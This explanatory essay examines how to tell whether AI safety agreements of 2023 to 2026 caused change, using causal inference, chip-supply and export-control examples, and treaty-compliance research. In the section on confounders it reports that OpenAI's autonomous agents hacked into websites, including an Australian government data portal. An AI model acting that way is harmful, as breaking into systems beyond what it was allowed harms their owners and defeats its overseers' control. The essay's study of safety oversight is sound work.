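# Separating the effects of AI safety agreements from other causes of change

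## What does it mean to say that an AI safety agreement had an effect?

An AI safety agreement is a commitment that several companies or states make to one another or to a government about the dangers of advanced AI. It may be legally binding or voluntary. A policy that one company writes for itself is not an agreement, though a company may write such a policy because it signed an agreement. Evaluating an agreement means asking whether it caused anything that would not have happened anyway. Economists and political scientists have asked this about treaties on pollution, finance and weapons for decades, and most of the available methods come from their work. The AI record is short and consists mainly of four agreements, the oldest from July 2023 and the two newest from September 2026.

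### The agreements of 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration obtained the first set of promises, which were voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July 2023, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists testing before release first, both inside and outside the company. The companies also promised to invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content with watermarks or similar marks, and share information about risks.

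The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Sixteen companies joined at the start, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework stating when a model's severe risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.

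On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies committed to four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into technical systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee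 of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as the National Law Review points out, it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The companies have since accepted some deadlines, including the end of 2026 for hiring an auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

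The fourth agreement is between states. At a summit in Washington that same September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish what a White House fact sheet called a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such promise in any written statement from the talks, so an evaluator of that understanding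 would have no text to start from.

### Effect as a difference between two outcomes

Suppose a group of AI companies signs an agreement on outside testing. Before the agreement, the signatories send 40% of their new models to outside testers, and two years after it they send 70%. Suppose also that large customers began to insist on outside tests during those two years, and that the share would have risen to 65% without the agreement. Then the agreement raised the share by 5 points, and the other 25 points of the increase would have happened anyway.

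In general, the effect of an agreement is what happened minus what would have happened without it. Statisticians write this with two values of the same outcome at the same date. Let Y be the share of new models that go to outside testers two years on. Y(1) is that share if the agreement exists, and Y(0) is that share if it does not. Then

effect = Y(1) − Y(0) = 70 − 65 = 5 points.

Note that Y(0) is not the 40% from before the agreement. The 40% belongs to an earlier date, and Y(0) belongs to the same date as Y(1) in a world where nobody signed. The observed rise contains both the effect and whatever would have happened regardless:

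70 − 40 = (70 − 65) + (65 − 40) = 5 + 25.

An agreement's effect can be larger than the observed change. If a price war between developers would have pushed outside testing down to 30%, an agreement that resulted in the same 70% would have had an effect of 40 points, more than the whole visible rise. If testing had stayed at 40% while competition was pushing it down, the agreement could have had a large effect without any visible change. The effect can also be negative. If the share would have reached 75% without the agreement, but the agreement gave companies a comfortable standard to settle at, it had an effect of −5 points.

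Nobody can observe Y(0) for companies that signed, because they reach the agreement's second anniversary only once, with the agreement in place. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better record-keeping does not solve it, since even a perfect count of every outside test would give Y(1) exactly and leave Y(0) as uncertain as before. The 65% in the example is available only because the example is invented. In a real evaluation somebody has to estimate it, and that estimate is the no-agreement baseline. Medical researchers get the equivalent baseline by giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others at random, so that the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated one. No one assigns AI companies to agreements at random, and there are only a handful of companies to assign.

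The dates alone don't show whether the July 2023 commitments led to the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body for safety research and best practices. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum soon after the commitments. Four rivals need time to set up a joint body, so some of the planning probably came before the commitments were announced. The commitments could still be responsible, because officials had drawn up the terms in consultation with the companies, and the idea for the Forum could have come out of those talks.

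"Without the agreement" could also mean either a world in which the parties signed nothing and governments did nothing else, or one in which something else took the agreement's place. The choice matters a good deal for the White House Accord. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the National Law Review reads this as a possible starting point for legislation rather than an alternative to it. Suppose that, with no Accord, Congress would have passed a law requiring outside audits. The Accord could then have reduced auditing compared with that world, even if it increased auditing compared with a world that had neither the Accord nor the law. Both results would be correct answers to different questions. For judging whether the agreement was worth having, the more useful baseline is usually the most likely alternative, including any law that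 the agreement displaced.

### Confounders, mediators and compliance

A confounder is something that affects both whether or when an agreement is made and the outcome used to judge it. AI incidents are an obvious candidate. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An incident like that could lead executives to sign an agreement, and could also lead them to hire outside testers that month whether or not they signed. Testing would then rise after the agreement even if the agreement had no effect. The same concern can also prompt government measures. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for federal review of frontier models before release, seemingly in response to their cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm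 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A mediator is a step through which the agreement produces its effect. If a company hires an auditor because the Accord commits it to, and the auditor's findings lead it to tighten security, the audit is a mediator. Well-meant analyses often go wrong by adjusting for mediators as if they were confounders. Adjusting for a confounder, for instance by comparing companies that went through the same incident, brings the estimate closer to the truth, but adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the agreement's effect that passes through it. Suppose all 5 points in the invented example arise because the agreement leads signatories to hire auditors, who then arrange the tests. An analyst who compares signatories only with outsiders that have equally busy auditors, to make the comparison fair, may well find no difference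 and wrongly conclude that the agreement failed.

The same activity can be a step through which an agreement worked or a result of something else, depending on why it happened. Developers were already running their own evaluations and publishing safety assessments before the Accord, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. An agreement made in September 2026 cannot have worked through a testing programme from 2025 unless the company built the programme in expectation of that agreement. An audit that a signatory first commissions in November 2026 might have been prompted by the agreement or by the summer's incidents. Telling these apart requires knowing when and why the company acted, which a list of companies with auditors does not show.

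Compliance is conduct that matches what the agreement calls for, whatever the reason for it. It is easy to mistake for an effect. In the invented example, signatories send 70% of new models to outside testers and would have sent 65% without the agreement. If the agreement calls for 60%, they comply, but they would have done so without signing. If it calls for 90%, they fail to comply, even though the agreement has added 5 points. The companies that made the 2023 commitments might also have complied with many of them without signing, since *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* remarked at the time that they might already be following most of them.

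### Three levels at which to look for an effect

So far Y has been the share of models that outside testers see, but it could be something else, and a claim that an agreement "worked" means little without a stated Y. The possible choices fall into three levels. The first is what the parties adopt, such as policies, audit contracts, board committees or a telephone line between two capitals. The second is what they do, such as how thoroughly they test models, how fast they train new ones and how well they guard them against theft. The third is the resulting risk, meaning the chance that AI systems cause serious harm and how bad the harm would be. Scholars of environmental treaties call roughly the same levels output, outcome and impact. Each level has its own Y(1) and Y(0), and an effect on one does not guarantee an effect on the next.

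An agreement's effect on what companies adopt can differ from its effect on their conduct. All six signatories of the Accord could hire an auditor and appoint a board committee on time, entirely because of the Accord. But the Accord sets no standards for who qualifies as independent, what methods the auditor must use or what the committee must do about a bad finding, and it doesn't require companies to publish the reports, as the National Law Review observes. A company could therefore give its auditor a narrow brief and carry on training and releasing models exactly as before. The Accord would then have a large effect on adoption but none on conduct. An agreement might also affect conduct without affecting adoption, for example if a laboratory tightened its security during the negotiations but didn't adopt a new written policy.

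Showing that an agreement reduced risk is harder than showing that it changed conduct, because testing a model neither makes it safe nor proves that it is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes in a test's wording can shift the results considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every situation in which a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has said that such evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably poses little danger of helping someone build a bioweapon, but a model that can answer them does not necessarily pose much, since answering questions is far from guiding a novice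 through the work.

An increase in testing can lead to a much smaller reduction in flawed models, as some more invented figures show. Suppose the signatories release 100 new models, and the agreement sends 5 more of them to outside testers. Suppose also that one model in ten has a serious flaw that its maker missed, that outside testers find half of such flaws, and that companies fix four out of five of the flaws reported to them. The agreement then removes 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 flawed models per hundred, or one in every five hundred released. (Starting from the mistaken 30 points would have given 1.2 per hundred, six times as many.) Even this assumes that the 5 extra models are as dangerous as the rest. If companies send out their harmless models and keep the most capable ones in-house, the share tested rises but the risk hardly changes. On the other hand, removing even 0.2 flawed models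 per hundred is a large benefit if the one flaw that testing catches would have led to a disaster.

An evaluator also can't judge an agreement by waiting to see whether harm occurs. The US-China incident channel, for example, would be useful mainly in a crisis, such as one in which AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure and each government has to decide whether the other ordered an attack. Years may pass without such a crisis, and the channel would be silent during them whether or not it would work when needed. Even quite large effects are hard to detect this way. If an agreement halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years with no disaster is about 90% with the agreement and about 82% without it, so a decade without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the agreement had reduced the risk. Risk can also grow under an agreement that works if models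 become more capable every year, because it would have grown faster without the agreement.

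## What else moves the outcomes that an AI agreement is meant to change?

Chip supplies, investors, rivals, accidents and governments all affect how thoroughly AI companies test and secure their models and how fast they train new ones. Any of these can be mistaken for an agreement's effect if it pushes in the same direction, or hide that effect if it pushes in the opposite direction.

### Chips, memory, power and better algorithms

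Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, depends mainly on how many advanced chips a developer can get and how long it runs them. Nvidia is the largest seller of those chips, so its accounts give a rough idea of how fast the supply is growing. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Revenue is an imperfect measure of compute because prices change and newer chips usually do more calculation per dollar.

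Nvidia's sales growth was also uneven. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), sales to the largest cloud operators rose 71% in a year to $60.1 billion, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion. Google and Meta, which signed the White House Accord, presumably belong to the first group. Comparing them with smaller companies that didn't sign would mean comparing buyers whose chip purchases were growing at very different rates.

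Growth in compute can hide an agreement's effect on the pace of development. Suppose a signatory trains its largest model with 20% less compute than it would have used without the agreement, while its available compute doubles. Its largest training run then grows from 100 units to 160 instead of 200, but the company's records show only the growth. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected progress to remain rapid but wanted it "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody could check whether development had slowed in that sense by looking at its speed alone.

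A shortage has the opposite result, since it slows everyone's training, and a slowdown after an agreement looks like restraint. Memory chips are one possible bottleneck. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. Nvidia had made $279 billion of those commitments by late July, two months before the Accord, so much of the hardware that reaches data centres in 2027 will come from orders placed before anyone signed. The growth that this hardware allows belongs in the no-agreement baseline. Electricity and building sites are another bottleneck. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* mentions the logistical and political difficulties of building data centres in the United States. If a town refuses planning permission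 for a signatory's data centre, the company may train its next model later than planned for reasons unrelated to safety.

Algorithmic efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, is harder to observe. It improves as researchers find better ways to train models. Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 100 units of compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given level of ability. A run at the cap then produces a model that would previously have taken 200 units. An evaluator who tracks what models can do will see them improve even if the agreement has greatly reduced compute. If the evaluator tracks compute instead, a company that uses less because its methods improved will appear to be deliberately limiting its use. The cap might also encourage companies to look for more efficient methods, in which case the agreement caused some of the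 improvement.

### Money and competition

Companies that need investors have reasons to look careful apart from any agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards very large share sales in 2026, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. A company preparing to sell shares may want an outside auditor and a board committee on risk because investors expect them, and both are among the Accord's four layers of control. But investors also want growth, and a company with a high valuation to justify may release models sooner than it otherwise would. Spending does not appear to be slowing. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, up from $115.8 billion.

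There is no comparable figure for competition between laboratories, but people who work in them describe it as strong. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The statement describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If a rival releases a strong new model, a company that has signed a safety agreement may cut its testing short, which hides the agreement's effect. If the rival runs into technical trouble, the company can test for longer, and an evaluator may credit the agreement for the extra testing.

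Competition is hard to control for because an agreement may work by changing it. A company that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken takes less of a risk by slowing down if its competitors promise to do the same. Comparing only companies under equal competitive pressure would then leave out the effect that the agreement was meant to have.

### Incidents, export controls and changes of government

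Public alarm can prompt several responses at once. According to the Los Angeles Times, laboratory heads called for slower AI development in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology's dangers, and within days senators from both parties were proposing forms of oversight. An agreement reached in such a period is only one possible explanation for what companies do next.

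An evaluator could easily misattribute a new board panel at Nvidia to the Accord. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the Accord in September and resigned in November after disclosures about his personal conduct, which also drew attention to the company's sales in China. Five days later, Nvidia announced a board panel to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Accord also calls for a board committee, so someone counting new committees among the signatories might include this one. But the panel deals with export controls rather than the safety of AI models, and its timing suggests that the scandal prompted it.

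Export controls make it particularly hard to judge the effects of agreements between the United States and China. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, issued a rule on renting out chips abroad. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were scheduled to meet in Shenzhen. If Chinese developers train fewer large models in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from the dates whether the talks or the rule contributed.

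The same rule could have a large effect that never shows up in total chip sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss of revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. (Both forecasts come from The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which summarised a TechCrunch report.) If Kress is right, the rule could shift many chips from one country's companies to another's without changing the total sold.

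A change of government can alter both the agreements on offer and the other conditions that affect outcomes. The Biden administration had written a broad rule on where advanced chips could go, and the Trump administration shelved it in May 2025. According to Mint, that decision led to the growth in Chinese firms' remote access to such chips. The 2023 voluntary commitments also came from the Biden White House, and its successor favoured lighter regulation. If a signatory tested its models less in 2025 than in 2024, the commitments may have lost their effect, or the company may have concluded that the new government cared less about testing.

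### Which of these should an evaluator adjust for?

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to the things they affect. For a company's spending on safety, a simple one looks like this:

- incident → agreement
- incident → safety spending
- agreement → audit → safety spending

The agreement affects spending through the audit, which is part of the effect an evaluator wants to measure. The incident also influenced both the agreement and the spending, so the two would be linked even if the agreement did nothing. The evaluator therefore wants to control for the incident but not for the audit.

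Suppose 20 companies can sign an agreement, and 10 of them have recently had a serious incident. An incident adds $10 million to a company's yearly safety spending, and signing adds $2 million. Most of the companies that had an incident sign the agreement, and most of the others don't.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 8 companies, each up $12 million | 2 companies, each up $10 million |
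| Had no incident | 2 companies, each up $2 million | 8 companies, no change |

Signatories raised their spending by $10 million on average, and the others by $2 million. The difference of $8 million is four times the true effect. Comparing companies within either row adjusts for the incident and gives the correct difference of $2 million.

The audit is a mediator, so an evaluator should not adjust for it. If $1.5 million of the $2 million goes to fixing problems that the required audits uncover, comparing only companies with similar audits would make the effect look like about $0.5 million. An evaluator should adjust for earlier audits, however, because a company that was already hiring auditors may have been more willing to sign and more likely to spend on safety anyway. Evaluators therefore generally adjust for differences that existed before the agreement but not for later changes, provided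 that nobody had begun to act in expectation of the agreement.

Growth in chip supply isn't strictly a confounder if it doesn't influence who signs an agreement or when. Its ups and downs would tend to average out across hundreds of agreements signed at different times. But when there are only a few agreements, two of them signed in the same month, a change in chip supply that happens to coincide with the signings can distort the estimated effect as much as a confounder can.

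Choosing which companies to study can create a false effect even when no confounder exists. Suppose 40 companies are at the frontier, meaning that their models are among the most capable. Twenty sign an agreement, and 10 companies in each group have plenty of compute. Companies with plenty of compute send 60% of their models to outside testers, and the rest send 40%. The agreement has no effect on testing, so signatories and non-signatories both average 50%. But it takes up time, and the 10 signatories with little compute fall behind while the other 30 companies keep up. A study of only the companies still at the frontier would find that signatories average 60% and non-signatories average 50%.

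Three years later, an evaluator studies the 30 companies still at the frontier. The 10 remaining signatories all have plenty of compute, and they test 60% of their models. The 20 non-signatories are still an even mix of companies with high and low compute, and they average 50%. The agreement appears to have raised testing by 10 points, but it only pushed out the signatories that tested least. Statisticians call being at the frontier a collider, because the agreement and compute both affect it. Signing and compute are unrelated among all 40 original companies but become correlated when the evaluator looks only at the 30 that remain. Evaluators can avoid this error by listing the companies that were at the frontier before the agreement and following all of them, including those that later drop out.

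### Why did so few H200 chips reach China in 2026?

The H200 is an older Nvidia chip that is still useful for training AI models. The US government barred its sale to China until Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials would now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. Exporters had to certify that US customers would not face delays and that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. Buyers had to screen remote users of the chips, and an independent US laboratory had to check a sample from each batch.

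Few chips arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, sources told Reuters in a report carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

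American restriction is one possible explanation. By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba got approval for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested, though Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all they requested. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different explanation, describing "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to develop their own chips, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

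The import figure can't decide between these explanations. A chip enters China through official channels only if Washington licenses it, Beijing admits it and a company there wants to buy it, so

imports ≤ the smallest of (US licences, Chinese import permits, orders).

The number of chips that reach China is limited by whichever is smallest of the number Washington licenses, the number Beijing admits and the number buyers order. If Washington licenses 880,000 chips and buyers order 50,000, at most 50,000 arrive. The limit is the same if buyers want 3 million and Beijing admits 50,000, or if Washington licenses only 50,000 when Beijing and the buyers would accept far more.

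Prices are more informative than quantities sold. A restriction and weak demand both reduce sales, but a restriction tends to raise the price and weak demand tends to lower it. One of the Reuters sources said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That increase is hard to explain if buyers didn't want the chip, although the report comes from a single anonymous source, and a worldwide shortage of chips or memory could account for part of the rise.

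The same Reuters report describes about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. This may be weaker evidence of demand than it seems. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. In the quarter before, when those sales began, they were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, according to Business Today. Sales over the two quarters were therefore at most about $3.3 billion, or $5,500 for each of 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what the chips would sell for. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales to China, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

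Beijing's import policy was probably the tightest limit for most of the year. Washington had approved far more chips by May than had arrived by November. Reuters also cited a July report in The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000. Bessent may still have been right that orders were scarce, since companies that expect their government to refuse an import have little reason to order it. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already argued in December 2025 that China was turning the chips down to support its own manufacturers.

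If that reading is correct, the American limit on licences had little effect on imports in 2026, because Beijing was admitting so few chips that approving all 3.4 million would have made little difference. The January rule probably increased imports slightly, because the alternative was refusing almost every application. Earlier American controls may have had a much larger effect. Nvidia, which has an interest in saying so, argued in December 2025 that three years of export controls had strengthened its foreign competitors. If the controls also persuaded Beijing to stop relying on American chips, then Beijing's import policy is partly an effect of those controls, and an evaluator who treats it as a separate cause will underestimate what the controls did.

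The buyers may also have influenced the January rule. Alibaba and ByteDance commented on its proposed licence conditions through Nvidia, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their changes. If it did, the companies' plans would be a confounder, because they influenced both the rule and the number of chips the companies later bought.

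Even if we could accurately explain the H200 figure, we would know little about how much computing power Chinese developers had, because the figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the US bans from export to China. If the US and China had agreed in January 2026 to limit the compute used for training in China, the low H200 imports that followed would have looked like restraint, even if developers had made up the difference with rented or smuggled chips.

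## Why does good compliance not show that an agreement worked?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. In the early 1990s several lawyers and political scientists, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes, Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, concluded from this record that punishment matters little. In their view, a state that breaks a treaty has usually misread an ambiguous text, lacks the money or staff to carry it out, or has run into economic or social changes beyond its control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party does. Because these scholars treated breaches as problems to manage, their critics called them the managerial school.

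Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding about compliance but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Unless she knows how hard the music was, she can learn little about the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes.

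Governments rarely spend years negotiating terms they expect to break, so most existing treaties are ones their parties can keep. This is called selection into agreements. States already willing to act tend to sign, and negotiators tend to write terms that the signatories can easily meet. High compliance might mean that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, or that they only make treaties that need very little enforcement.

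A treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, so measuring it requires a no-agreement baseline. They suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or the trend up to that day, and admit that both are crude. The choice can make a large difference. In the invented example of outside testing, signatories tested 40% of their models before the agreement and would have reached 65% without it. A requirement to test 70% looks 30 points deep if we measure from the day of signing, but it is only 5 points deep compared with what signatories would have done anyway.

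An agreement can also change the conduct of parties who break it, as in the version of that example where they promised to test 90% of their models and tested only 70%. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011) say in *Political Science Research on International Law* that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance.

### Why deeper cuts need longer punishment

Downs and colleagues used a model of tariffs to show why shallow treaties can survive without much enforcement. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cuts. If one country cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for some number of periods. Cheating is worthwhile only if the immediate gain exceeds what the cheater loses during this punishment.

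As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A simplified version with invented payoffs shows what follows. Suppose that a cut of x percentage points is worth 2x a year to each country, and that cheating brings an extra x² for one year. Suppose also that each country values a benefit next year at 95% of the same benefit this year. Then n years of punishment deter cheating only if

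x² ≤ 2x(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

Dividing both sides by x gives

x ≤ 2(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

A cut of 10 points needs six years of punishment, and a cut of 20 points needs fifteen. The sum in brackets never exceeds 19 however long the punishment lasts, so no punishment can sustain a cut of more than 38 points. The original model uses different payoffs but gives a similar result. In that model, a 5% cut needs two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

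If the model is right, the good record of shallow treaties is very weak evidence about whether states would keep deep ones. Some of the history fits the model. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what the two sides already had or were building. Its successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. In trade, enforcement became stricter as the rules did. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed that veto.

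One reply from the managerial school is that some deep agreements have had no provisions for punishment, such as the START treaty, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so the cuts may have been shallower than they look. That is a fair point, but it leaves the treaty's depth unknown rather than showing that the treaty was shallow.

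Another reply is that under many agreements, no one gains by cheating. If two countries agree on which radio frequencies their ships will use, neither benefits from switching. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would be much weaker if such cases were typical of important regulation. Chayes and Chayes also argued that only powerful states can impose punishment, and that punishing a minor breach can set off a long cycle of retaliation. They thought openness could often deter violations instead, because a state has less to gain from a violation it expects others to discover.

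Both sides claim support from the treaties on oil pollution from tankers. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors can check a ship's tanks much more easily than they can catch it dumping oil, which supports the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The inspections and the penalty probably both mattered, since a port can't detain a ship for a breach nobody can detect.

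### Do treaties constrain their members or only screen them?

A treaty can constrain its members, by making them behave differently, or screen them, by mainly attracting governments that would have behaved that way anyway. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) links screening to the difficulty of joining and constraint to the consequences of breaking the treaty. If joining is hard, for example because a government must win a difficult vote in its legislature, governments that don't intend to comply will stay out. If breaking the treaty has serious consequences, even a government that regrets joining has a reason to comply.

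Political scientists have debated this question most thoroughly in the case of Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, for instance by denying importers foreign currency. In 2000 Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after adjusting for economic conditions and other measurable differences. She argued that this was because a government damages its reputation with markets if it breaks a legal promise.

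Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in about 26% of their records, and non-signatories in about 76%. But much of this difference existed before those countries signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before signing. The IMF generally encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

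Statistical controls can adjust for a country's growth rate or reserves, but not for something nobody measured, such as a new government's enthusiasm for open markets. Von Stein tried to correct for such influences with three equations, which predict whether a country signs, whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and whether a non-signatory does. If countries that were not expected to sign do so, and also impose fewer restrictions than expected, something unmeasured is probably causing both. The model estimates the strength of that link and subtracts its contribution from the apparent effect of signing. For signatories the estimated correlation was −0.53, which is fairly strong on a scale from −1 to 1. After the correction, signatories were 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in their first year of liberalisation, and the effect almost disappeared after that. Von Stein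 concluded that the article mostly selects countries that were already inclined to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both select governments that are likely to comply and constrain them after they sign. A government may sincerely intend to comply when it signs, face a financial crisis five years later and then keep its promise because breaking it would harm its interests. They also argued that when governments remove restrictions in preparation for signing, the treaty may be part of the reason. If so, a method that attributes all changes before signing to selection will underestimate the treaty's effect.

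They also found a technical fault in von Stein's signing equation. One of its variables marks the years after a country has signed, so it identifies signatories with certainty. An equation like that has no stable best estimate, and this one gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999%. When Simmons and Hopkins reran the model without the correction for unmeasured influences, the estimated effect of signing for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from 12.9 points to 16.4. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, such as how each handled the time since a country's last restriction.

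Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar non-signatory. They observed 66 signatories for six years each, from four years before signing to one year after. They looked for matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. Each pair had the same average record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated probability of signing. To capture enthusiasm for open markets, they also considered whether a country allowed capital to move freely, belonged to the main trade agreement and was democratic. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data.

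Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by an estimated 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and 24.2 points in the following year. Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a slight increase to a reduction of 35.6 points for the first, and from a reduction of 3.9 points to one of 43.1 for the second.

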